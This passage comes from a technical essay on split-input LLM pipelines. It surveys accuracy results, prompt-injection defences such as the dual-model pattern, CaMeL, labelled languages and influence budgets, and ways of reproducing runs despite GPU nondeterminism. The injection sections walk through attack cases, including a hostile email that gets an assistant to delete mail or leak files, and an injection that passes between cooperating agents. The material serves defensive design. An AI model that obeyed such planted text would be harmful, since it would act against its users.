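Scores for open questions and summaries measure overlap with a reference text, and scores for the other tasks are accuracies. On the number task, GPT-4o mini run on pieces of the input also beat a single call to the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 0.33.

Splitting the input did not help models identify a masked speaker in a script, which requires knowing how the characters talk to and about each other throughout. Llama scored 0.17 with pieces of 64,000 tokens and 0.04 with pieces of 1,000. Fixed splitting has also performed worse on questions about code repositories, where one file often depends on another.

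The table slightly overstates the benefit of splitting, because it uses the piece size that turned out best for each task. Xu and colleagues tested whether a few trial documents are enough to choose the size. Sizes chosen using five documents per size usually scored close to the best. With only three, Llama scored 0.55 on open questions, slightly below the 0.56 of a single call.

The setup also differs from the leaf principle because models wrote the prompts and merged the answers. In the number task, code could have done the final comparison without error.

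All these models date from 2024, and later tests are less favourable to splitting. *ChunkRank* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 on documents of more than 8,000 tokens, cut into pieces of up to 6,000. A leaf could return nothing if its piece held no answer, and the code took the first answer it got. On questions with the answer in one passage, splitting scored almost the same as a single call, with 36% against 35% on one dataset and 59% against 57% on another. Both methods used about the same number of input tokens. On questions that combine several passages, splitting scored 35% and the single call 55%. That comparison puts splitting at a disadvantage, because the documents in that test averaged only 1,300 tokens, so they hardly needed splitting, and were deliberately cut into pieces of 256.

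The same test shows a loss from merging. On the dataset where splitting scored 59%, choosing the best leaf answer every time would have scored 68%. Ranking the answers by their similarity to the question scored lower still, at 51%.

In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026) sent whole PDF files to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy was 43 points lower on documents of 125 to 150 pages than on documents of 50 to 75 pages, mostly because the service rejected requests that exceeded its size limit. Splitting the documents to fit the limit and merging the answers recovered none of the lost accuracy. The model could find the evidence when it was able to search the document and open pages itself, and accuracy then varied by at most 5 points across all lengths.

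### Reading the text more than once

A fixed pipeline can recover some of what a single pass loses by going through the text several times. For example, it can find an exact median this way with short leaf answers. If the numbers are all whole and below one million, the search takes at most 20 rounds. In each round, the code picks the midpoint of the remaining range, and every leaf returns how many of its numbers are smaller. The total shows which half contains the median. This takes up to 20 times as many calls as a single pass, and one badly wrong total can send the search into the wrong half.

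Two rounds are enough to supply the contract's definitions. In the first, the leaf calls extract every definition, and the code stores them by term. In the second, the code searches each piece for defined terms and inserts the matching definitions before it. The input stays bounded if the code caps the length of the added definitions. The model now reads page 90 with the definition of "Affiliates". But if page 40 forbids all transfers abroad without using a defined term, the code won't add that rule to the input for page 90.

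The more flexible approach is to let the model choose what to read. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, stored long inputs as files and had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read parts of them with ordinary text commands. When the conversation passed a set length (12,000 tokens in one configuration), the model wrote a summary of its progress and continued from there. Across seven benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 0.4 points lower to 40 points higher than when the model read the whole input at once.

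Summaries of limited size still lose information. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that watches a long series of coin tosses and later has to report the result of one. No summary of fixed length can hold every result, so they suggest keeping the full record in a file where the agent can look up the toss it needs.

Short inputs therefore don't have to reduce accuracy, even when the answer depends on distant passages. A model that finds the word "Affiliates" on page 90 can search for its definition and then check page 40 for anything about transfers. But this requires letting the model decide what to read next and when to stop reading, decisions that the leaf principle reserves for fixed code.

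## Untrusted text inside a leaf

When a model decides what to read or do next, anyone who can place text in its input can try to influence that decision. In prompt injection, the model treats text in the data as an instruction. The attack works because software joins the developer's instructions and the data into a single input. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow the instructions in one part of its input and treat the rest only as data.

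### How a sentence becomes an action

A model by itself only produces text, so a hostile sentence can at worst spoil the reply. Tools change this, as Willison explains in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). The developer tells the model to request a tool by writing a line in a special format, such as `action:search_email(...)`. Ordinary code scans each reply for such lines, carries out the action, and adds the result to the next prompt. Suppose an incoming email contains an instruction to delete all the user's emails. If the model's reply then includes a correctly formatted delete line, the code deletes them, because it has no way to determine whether the user or the sender wanted this. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because the attacker tricks it into using authority that the attacker lacks.

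One defence is a filter that looks for suspicious text. Trooskens and colleagues put one in front of their pipeline, and it was 96.7% accurate in their tests. Willison argues that even 99% is a failing grade in security, because attackers search for the remaining 1%. If a filter has an independent 1% chance of missing each attack, someone who sends 100 attacks has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

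### What hostile text can do inside a leaf

Confinement limits what a model can cause if hostile text misleads it. If a leaf has no tools and the code after it accepts only a value of a fixed type, hostile text can make that value wrong but cannot add a step to the program.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. If one model reads all the files and sends the email, a hostile file could make it send private files to an attacker. In the safer version, a separate model call reads each file and returns only yes or no. A hostile file can still get itself marked as an invoice, but the attacker could have done the same by planting a real invoice.

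The type determines how much influence hostile text has. A common measure of this influence is bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible values. The last row assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| What the leaf returns | Possible values | Bits | What hostile text can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | Reverse one answer |
| A whole number from 0 to 200 | 201 | 7.7 | Change a total by up to 200 |
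| 200 tokens of free text | about 10^940 | about 3,100 | Write almost anything, including instructions for a later model call |

The number of bits in a leaf's output measures how much choice an attacker has, but not how much harm a choice can do. A single "yes" can approve a payment if the pipeline is written to pay on "yes".

How much a hostile input can change the result depends on the composition operator, just as it does for accidental errors. If the code counts complaints among 1,000 letters, one hostile letter with its own leaf can change the count by at most one. With an "any positive" operator, one hostile contract can turn a correct "no" into "yes". If the code adds up invoice amounts of up to a million dollars, one hostile invoice can add almost a million to the total, but it can move the median by only about one place in the sorted list.

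Hostile text can also corrupt answers about other text in the same leaf. In the printed λ-RLM trace, each leaf held about 200 quiz questions, and the counts totalled 200 descriptions and 240 numeric values. Suppose one hostile question in the first leaf made the model report 200 descriptions and no numeric values, instead of 45 and 52. The totals would become 355 and 188, reversing the final answer. With one question per leaf, the same hostile question could change only its own label. Smaller leaves therefore limit the damage but require more calls.

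A yes/no field also needs a third value for texts that contain no answer, or the model has to guess. *SPA* (2026) instructs its tool-less model to use an explicit failure value when the schema has one. Adding a third value only raises the field's capacity from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits.

### The dual-model pattern

Willison proposed using two models for assistants that need both tools and untrusted text. A privileged model has tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Between them is the controller, an ordinary program that stores the text under variable names. A request to summarise the latest email goes like this:

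1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1`, and tells the privileged model only the name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`. The controller puts the summary on the user's screen.

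Willison allows one exception to the separation. If the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its reply is one of them and pass it on. He warns against passing on free text, because an attack in the original email can make the quarantined model write another attack into its reply.

In a leaf-only pipeline, fixed code replaces the privileged model, so there is no model with tools to attack. A privileged model is useful when people cannot write the program in advance because each user asks for something different.

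Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, including the dual-model pattern, that share one rule. Once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Cause a wrong choice from the list, if the request itself is hostile |
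| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate call reads each document and returns a restricted value | Falsify the value for that document |
| Dual model | The privileged model handles untrusted text only by variable name | Falsify the text stored under a name |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before it reads any data | Change the data that the program handles |
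| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes the final reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

Map-reduce is the pattern closest to the leaf principle. Its last step can be ordinary code or a model with tools, as long as code first checks that each leaf answer has an expected form, such as a number. Hostile text can still cause harm when the list of steps is fixed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a plan containing only "find files" and "move files" can move private files to a public drive if hostile text affects which files the plan finds.

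### CaMeL

The dual-model pattern leaves a gap when an action depends on a value from untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed this out in 2025 and designed CaMeL to close the gap.

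In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before anything reads the data. This simplified version follows Willison's example of a reminder to Bob:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Remember our meeting tomorrow")
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Because `address` comes from the untrusted email, it is untrusted too. A policy, which people have to write, allows `send_email` to run only with a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the interpreter can ask the user for approval. Willison worries that people who see many such requests will start approving everything.

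The protection has a large cost in completed tasks. *Trident* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, chat and office work, with attacks planted in the data:

| | GPT-4.1, no defence | GPT-4.1, CaMeL | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no defence | Claude Sonnet 4.5, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without attacks | 82.5% | 42.3% | 86.6% | 46.4% |
| Successful attacks | 34.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
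| Cost per run | $0.012 | $0.034 | $0.053 | $0.076 |

Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack by itself, so for that model the test shows what CaMeL costs but not what it prevents.

Much of the loss comes from the policies. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 67% of them with the policies off and 38% with them on. The overhead varies a lot between tests. In *AttriGuard* (2026), CaMeL raised the average running time with a Gemini model from 11 to 165 seconds and used 28 times as many output tokens. On 17 desktop computer tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reported model costs of $5.40 for CaMeL and $76.07 for FIDES, a rival design that also hides untrusted values from the planning model.

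CaMeL does worst when the data it reads determines what it should do. For example, one request in *Trident*'s own benchmark is to do whatever a caterer's email asks. On this benchmark, CaMeL with GPT-4.1 completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data. A leaf-only pipeline has the same difficulty, because nobody can write its steps before knowing what the caterer wants. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 41 defences and finds that most cannot support tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads.

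### When a later call reads free text

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes free text to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows this with three agents that each run CaMeL without data policies. The user asks the system to summarise all job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. The first agent requests the database records from a second, has a quarantined model summarise them, and then tells a third agent to send "this summary", including the summary text in the same message.

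The hostile instruction in the database never reaches the planning models of the first two agents. But the third agent receives the message as its user's request, so the instruction reaches its planning model, which adds a step that emails the data to an outside address. The remedy is to send the request and the data through separate channels and have the interpreter reject any request that contains data from a tool.

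*Can CaMeLs Talk?* ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with separate channels. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without a defence, but according to the paper, stronger attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in other tests. On a second benchmark, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separate channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average.

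λ-RLM has a milder form of the same weakness. For summaries and multi-hop searches, a final model call reads the free text from all the leaves. It has no tools, so hostile text cannot make it send anything, but a hostile sentence in one piece can reach this call and change the whole answer.

### Influence as a theorem

*The LLMbda Calculus* replaces CaMeL's hand-built tracking with rules that Garby, Gordon and Sands prove correct. Every value carries a label, which can mark it as untrusted, secret, both or neither. A value computed from two others gets the labels of both. A conversation with a model also has a label, so once untrusted text enters it, every later reply is untrusted. To isolate a call, a program copies the conversation, clears the copy, asks the question there and then discards the copy. A payment function can refuse any recipient labelled untrusted.

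The main theorem is the version of noninterference described earlier, applied here to two inputs that differ only in their untrusted parts. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of everything an observer of trusted values can see at the end of each run. If both programs always finish, μ and ν are identical, so hostile text has no effect on the trusted results. If they sometimes fail to finish, the difference has a limit:

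```
distance(μ, ν) ≤ (P(first does not finish) + P(second does not finish)) / 2
```

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that μ and ν give to each outcome of a finished run. If the runs fail to finish 2% and 4% of the time, the distance is at most 0.03. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem, which covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run. But the theorem relies on correct labels, so it gives no protection when a developer forgets to mark a web page as untrusted.

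Strict separation would also rule out useful programs, such as one that sorts an email into a category and puts the category in the subject line of its reply. The language therefore has an `endorse` command that marks an untrusted value as trusted. If the program endorses only values from a fixed list of n, each endorsement passes on at most log₂ n bits of the attacker's choice. The program has to endorse a copy of the value before checking it against the list, then release the copy only if it is on the list. Checking the value before endorsing it would mean branching on untrusted data, which makes everything inside the branch untrusted.

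Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in this language on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with nine attacks on each of 16 tasks and three repetitions. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the tasks without attacks, about double the rate of CaMeL with policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the task was to make a payment using details in a file, and the attack had replaced those details. The agent endorses account numbers and amounts, which do not come from a short list, so the log₂ n limit does not apply to them.

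The same tests show how much protection comes from fixing the steps before reading the data. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that a normal plan for the task would never contain. Fixing the plan first usually stops these attacks without labels. In the one exception, the task was to follow the instructions in a file precisely, and CaMeL wrote a loop with a branch for each tool. The file could then choose any action even though the program was fixed, and without policies an attack succeeded.

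### A budget for influence

A program that needs some answers from untrusted text can still limit their total influence. In *Trident*, a planning model never reads untrusted text but can send typed questions about it to a second model. Ordinary code deducts 1 bit from a budget for each yes/no answer and log₂ k bits for each choice among k categories. Free text uses none of this budget because the planner never sees it. A second budget covers reports of whether an action succeeded, at up to 1 bit each.

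If the answers have r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_q possible values, and β is the first budget, the limit follows from adding logarithms:

```
log₂ r₁ + log₂ r₂ + ... + log₂ r_q ≤ β
r₁ · r₂ · ... · r_q ≤ 2^β
```

The product is the number of different sequences of answers the planner can receive. With a second budget of σ, hostile text can cause at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible steps if the user's decisions and the models' random choices are fixed. *Trident* gives a Lean proof of this limit that holds even when planning depends on earlier answers. A loop that summarises eight web pages and never branches on a summary uses none of the budget for answers.

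The limit does not guarantee safety, because one bit can select a harmful action if the rules permit it. In its own benchmark, *Trident* completed 54% to 74% of the attacked tasks, depending on the model, at $0.10 to $0.24 per run. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, but up to 4.8% succeeded if the user approved everything. The budgets were too large to run out in these tests, so the results come from the rules on actions, the user's decisions and hiding the text.

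### Checking every possible input

An earlier argument for small inputs comes from alignment research, in Paul Christiano's work on security amplification and William Saunders's account of low-bandwidth oversight. Both consider large systems made of components that answer small questions. If a component can receive only a few distinct inputs, people can check its behaviour on all of them, so an attacker has no untested input to exploit.

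Checking every possible input is impractical for ordinary text, even when its length is bounded, because the number of inputs grows too fast with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token inputs and 1.25 × 10^14 three-token inputs. Checking all the three-token inputs at a million per second would take about four years. For a leaf that reads 1,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs has 4,699 digits. Testing a sample of ordinary letters can't replace an exhaustive check, because an attacker can search for the rare text on which the model fails.

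The argument works better for the leaves' outputs. Suppose 125 leaves each return yes or no. Their answers can combine in about 4 × 10^37 ways, but if the code passes on only the number of yes answers, the next step has just 126 possible inputs, and a developer can test them all. If the next step is a model call, the developer has to test each input repeatedly, because the reply can vary.

*Trident*'s planner receives more than this. On its benchmark tasks, the median counts were 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 bits for reports of success, depending on the model. A run with 19 and 5 bits allows about 17 million sequences of steps, and one with 26 and 10 bits allows about 69 billion. These limits are firm but far too high for anyone to review every sequence.

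## What a repeated run reproduces

Because nobody can review every possible run in advance, people often examine a run afterwards by repeating it, perhaps to find a bug or settle a dispute about a result. A second run can match the first in three ways:

- The steps are the same. The program cuts the text in the same places and calls the model on the same pieces, whatever the model answers.
- The result is the same when the code reuses the leaf answers recorded during the first run.
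- The leaf answers are the same when the program calls the model again.

The loop that summarises eight web pages makes eight model calls in the same order on every run, as long as the pages load. The code can rebuild exactly the same report from saved summaries. But if the program calls the model again for new summaries, their wording may change, and so may the report's.

A repeated run follows the same steps if its control flow is fixed and no branch depends on a leaf answer. If the code is deterministic, reusing the recorded answers also reproduces the result. If the run calls the model again, the answers may differ even when the steps are the same. In λ-RLM, the task type comes from a model call, so the steps repeat only if that call returns the same type or a developer sets the type in advance.

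### How much an agent's steps vary

The steps often differ between runs when a model controls them. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in a calendar, and ran each task ten times per model. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same request, so all the variation came from the models.

To compare two runs, the study counts how many tool names must be added, removed or replaced to turn one run's list of tool calls into the other's. It divides this count by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1. Two lists of four calls that differ in one place score 0.75. The average score was 0.87. The arguments passed to the tools, such as dates and search terms, had an average similarity of 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word.

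When runs differed, 60% of the first differences came in the first two steps. Agents that called their tools in a consistent order were right 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the others. Differences in the arguments passed to the tools did not predict errors. The correlation doesn't show that inconsistency causes errors, since a vague task can make an agent both less consistent and less accurate.

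Yagubyan used a temperature of 1.0, which allows a lot of random choice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus also tested temperature zero in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They ran three models in two agent programs on 500 software repair tasks, ten times at each of two temperatures, 60,000 runs in total. Across ten runs with identical settings, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

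Temperature zero did not reduce this spread. One model, Qwen3-32B, solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks at temperature zero. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. In one of the agent programs, another model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at zero.

Fixed control flow keeps the order of steps the same across runs, but it doesn't affect the text the model writes in each call.

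### Why a model varies at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the text can change only if the probabilities change. Rounding causes small changes in these probabilities. Models store most of their numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has two to three decimal digits of precision. The processor rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum.

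Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4:

```
one at a time:  ((1000 + 4) + 4) + 4  →  1000
in pairs:       (1000 + 4) + (4 + 4)  →  1000 + 8  →  1010
```

In the first line, 1004 rounds to 1000, so adding each 4 leaves the total at 1000. In the second line, the processor adds two of the 4s first to get 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010. The exact sum is 1012.

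The order of addition depends on how many other requests the server is processing. To save time, servers process requests from many users together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a sum of four numbers. If the batch contains one request, the graphics processor (GPU) has idle parts, so it splits the sum between two of them and then adds the two halves, as in the second line above. If the batch contains four requests, each part can handle whole sums, as in the first line. The same request can therefore get slightly different probabilities on a quiet server and on a busy one.

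Thinking Machines points out that the ordinary computation of a language model does not depend on the order in which the parts of a GPU finish, though many people blame that unpredictable order for differences between runs. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time. A server that receives the same set of requests also returns the same outputs, but a user controls only one of those requests.

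When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in probability can change which one is chosen. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the software chose "have" and generated every later token from a different text.

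In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them in batches of varying size. In most cases, the two outputs matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and almost no tokens matched after it.

### How much leaf answers vary

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, in Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 outputs and "New York City" in 8.

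Differences in wording are harmless if the code after the leaf uses only one value from the answer. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, therefore compared both the full text and the extracted answer. They ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed, which is the starting value for a program's random numbers. The models are old now, but few later studies separate the two measures so clearly. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, in percent of questions:

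| Questions | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Right in at least one run | Right in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of three objects | 36.8 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Humorous changes to names | 0.0 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 88.4 |
| Professional accounting | 4.6 | 66.7 | 89.0 | 57.8 |
| College mathematics | 0.0 | 50.0 | 88.0 | 44.0 |

On the questions about names, GPT-4o did not write identical text in all ten runs for any question, but it chose the same option every time for 95% of them. On college mathematics, the choices also varied between runs. Across all models and tasks, accuracy varied by up to 15 points from run to run.

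Longer outputs were associated with less stable answers, which is a reason to have leaves return a short value. But a pipeline with many leaves needs each leaf to be extremely stable. If each leaf independently has a 99.6% chance of giving the same answer in all ten runs, the chance that all 125 leaves in the million-token example do so is only 61%.

Atil and colleagues could not inspect the internals of the commercial services. When they ran one of the open models, Llama-3-8B, on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, its outputs did not vary.

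Even on a server the operator controls, changing the hardware can change the output. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero in twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Models that write long chains of reasoning varied most, because their outputs contain more near-ties between possible next tokens and more text after each one.

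With 32-bit numbers instead of BF16, both figures for that model fell to zero, but small differences remained on another mathematics test. Higher precision makes rounding errors smaller but does not remove them.

### Fixes and their costs

Thinking Machines' fix replaces the GPU's kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. The new kernels are batch-invariant, meaning they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

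Fixing the order slows the server because no single order is fast for both small and large batches. In a test of 1,000 short outputs from an 8-billion-parameter model, the normal server took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and one with a better attention kernel took 42.

Gond and colleagues measured the same approach in SGLang, a widely used server program, and found that it lowered the number of tokens per second by 24% to 36%. The slowdown also affected users who did not need determinism. With 11 requests in progress, only one of which needed a repeatable output, speed dropped from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

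Their own system, LLM-42, keeps the fast kernels and checks the output afterwards:

1. The server generates a number of tokens in the normal way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It recomputes these tokens together in a batch of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that position, and discards the rest.
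4. It continues from there, and also replaces the stored intermediate values with the recomputed ones.

For requests that need determinism, users receive only checked tokens. Other requests skip the check, so the server with 11 requests reached 911 tokens per second. When every request needed determinism, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one workload, and the server regenerated at most 11% of the tokens.

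CoRun prevents the mismatches instead of repairing them. It processes each prompt separately, so other requests cannot affect that stage. When generating answers, it keeps the batch size fixed, for example at 256 slots, and fills empty slots with dummy tokens. The server can still use most fast kernels, because they treat every slot alike when the batch size is fixed. On three large models, CoRun produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels.

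CoRun suits a busy server. When only one request was active and the batch had more than 64 places, nearly all the computation went to dummy tokens, and CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels. A pipeline that sends 125 leaf calls at once therefore benefits more from CoRun than one that makes them one after another.

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, LLM-42 performed much worse than its own paper reported. It discarded 18% of the tokens from one 8-billion-parameter model and 45% of those from a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some parts of its network for each token. A small rounding difference can change which parts the model activates. When all requests needed determinism, LLM-42 was slower than even the batch-invariant kernels. The two papers tested different models and loads, so a developer would have to measure the overhead on the pipeline's own traffic.

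A proof and a test support CoRun's determinism. The test used 32 prompts for each model, with at most eight output tokens per prompt, and compared both the text and the exact probabilities of the chosen tokens. Both matched. Comparing the probabilities was important because eight tokens would be far too few for a test of text alone, since the Feynman texts first differed at token 103.

All these guarantees assume the same hardware and software. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), neither batch-invariant kernels nor LLM-42 makes outputs match across different types of GPU. LayerCast, a method by Yuan and colleagues, reduces these mismatches by storing the model's weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. It uses 34% less memory than a model stored entirely in 32 bits, but outputs still diverge on up to 3.4% of problems.

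### Changes that no kernel can fix

A pipeline can send the same text twice without giving the model the same input. For example, some model software adds the current date to the prompt without showing it to the user. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that changing this hidden date changed the outputs, while repeated runs with a fixed date gave identical outputs. A run repeated a week later may therefore give a different answer, even on a deterministic server.

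Providers also change the models themselves. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a well-known early case in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, while the model's name stayed the same. OpenAI offers a seed parameter for repeatable sampling, but according to the blog zansara, the company promises only its best effort and warns that changes to its systems can alter the output. Each reply includes a `system_fingerprint` field, which helps users notice such a change but not undo it.

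When a provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat calls to it. A developer who needs to repeat calls years later has to use an open model and keep a copy of it, along with the server software and the same type of GPU.

### Recording the answers

Saving the leaf answers is much easier than making the model produce them again. Programmers already use this method in durable execution, which lets long-running programs survive crashes. Temporal, one of the best-known durable execution systems, divides a program into a workflow, which contains the control flow, and activities, which interact with the outside world. Model calls, database queries and web requests are activities.

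Temporal saves the result of each activity in a log called the event history. If the machine crashes after the fifth of eight summaries, Temporal reruns the workflow code from the first line. The code gets the first five summaries from the event history and makes new model calls only for the last three.

This works only if the workflow code makes the same decisions every time it sees the same history. The code must not read the clock, generate a random number or download a page directly, because a new value could make the code take steps that do not match the log. Temporal provides replacements that record the time or the random number once and return the same value on replay.

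Mistral's workflow software has similar rules but lets developers switch off the check that blocks forbidden calls. Mistral warns that a forbidden call then damages the history without raising an error until the next replay, often hours or days later.

Vanlightly (2025), in an introduction to the theory of durable execution, adds that activities don't have to be deterministic but must tolerate running twice. A machine can crash after an activity finishes but before its result reaches the log, so the activity runs again. Rerunning a leaf that only returns a summary adds one model call, but if an activity sends a payment, the developer has to make sure that the second attempt doesn't send it again.

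Recording also works without the leaf principle. Temporal, for example, also runs agents whose models choose the next step. After a crash, the workflow reads the model's earlier decisions from the history instead of calling the model for a new plan, so the replay is deterministic even though the original path was unpredictable.

Fixed control flow makes it easier to change part of a run before replaying it. Suppose MERGECOUNTS misread "1,024" as 1. The developer can correct the function and run it on the recorded leaf answers, which gives the right total without any new model calls. The developer can also replace one leaf answer and see how much the result changes. In an agent, a changed answer may lead the model to request a file it never opened in the original run, and the record contains no response to that request.

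A repeated run can reuse recorded answers only if the leaf inputs stay the same. If the developer changes the number of pieces the input is split into, each leaf gets a different input and needs a new call. The record also has to link each answer to its leaf, because answers from parallel calls can arrive in a different order.

### A test of added constraints

In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) tested how much repeatability developers gain when they constrain an agent step by step. The study used two invented tasks. One was to calculate the expected losses on 12 loans, four of which contained deliberate errors, and the other was to classify ten contract clauses by keywords with a fixed order of priority. Both tasks had four consecutive stages: load the data, check it, calculate or classify, and write a report.

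Two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, did each task 100 times under each of three conditions. In the baseline, the agent could call its tools freely. The second condition added a first set of constraints:

- The stages had a fixed order.
- Each stage allowed exactly one tool, and the model had to call it.
- Code checked the form of each tool's output before the next stage.
- If a check failed, the stage ran again, up to a fixed number of times.

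The third condition added a schema for the plan. Before any tool call, the model had to list the stages and their tools in a fixed format, and code compared the list with the permitted order. If the list did not match, the model could try again, twice by default.

Dhage defines the reproducibility rate as the share of runs whose complete record exactly matches the most common record in the group. Even one different word in the plan prevents a match.

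| Task | Model | Baseline | First constraints | With plan schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses | Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contract clauses | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loan losses | Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contract clauses | Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The first constraints raised the rate significantly for Gemma on the loans, lowered it significantly for both models on the contract, and made no clear difference for Qwen on the loans. Dhage then compared the parts of the records separately. The order of tools, the stages and the final outputs were nearly identical in successful runs, even in the baseline. Almost all the remaining variation was in the plan, which the model still wrote in free text. The model might write "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. The rate rose or fell depending on which phrasing was common among the 100 runs.

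The plan schema removed this variation, and three of the four combinations reached 1.000. Qwen reached 0.980 on the loans because in two runs it failed to call the required tool, even after all its retries. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 1.000 for all four. Mandl and colleagues write, more accurately, that most configurations became fully reproducible.

The jump to 1.000 is less impressive than it looks because, once a plan passes, the software records the approved list of stages and tools instead of the model's own text. Only one list can pass, so every accepted plan has the same record. The agents' actions hardly changed, because the first constraints had already fixed the order of stages and tools.

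The plan schema had little effect on the number of tokens, which stayed 15% to 17% below the baseline. Its effect on speed depended on the model. Compared with the baseline, Qwen was 14% to 25% faster and Gemma was 41% to 47% slower. Dhage did not count the attempts each model made to write a valid plan, but suspects that Gemma needed more.

The study also leaves out the hardest part of most pipelines. Ordinary code could do both tasks entirely, and neither task has branches or needs a judgement on which competent people might disagree. The results therefore show that fixed stages can be repeated, but not how often a model would repeat a difficult leaf answer.

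### Wrong in the same way every time

A pipeline can have a reproducibility rate of 1.000 and still give a wrong result in every run, so Dhage reports correctness separately. Replay has the same limit, because the code reads the original leaf answers from the log, including any wrong ones.

Making the model deterministic can also hide errors that variation would reveal. Different answers to the same leaf input are a warning of possible error, but a deterministic server at temperature zero returns the same answer every time, so a vote among a hundred calls provides no more information than a single call.

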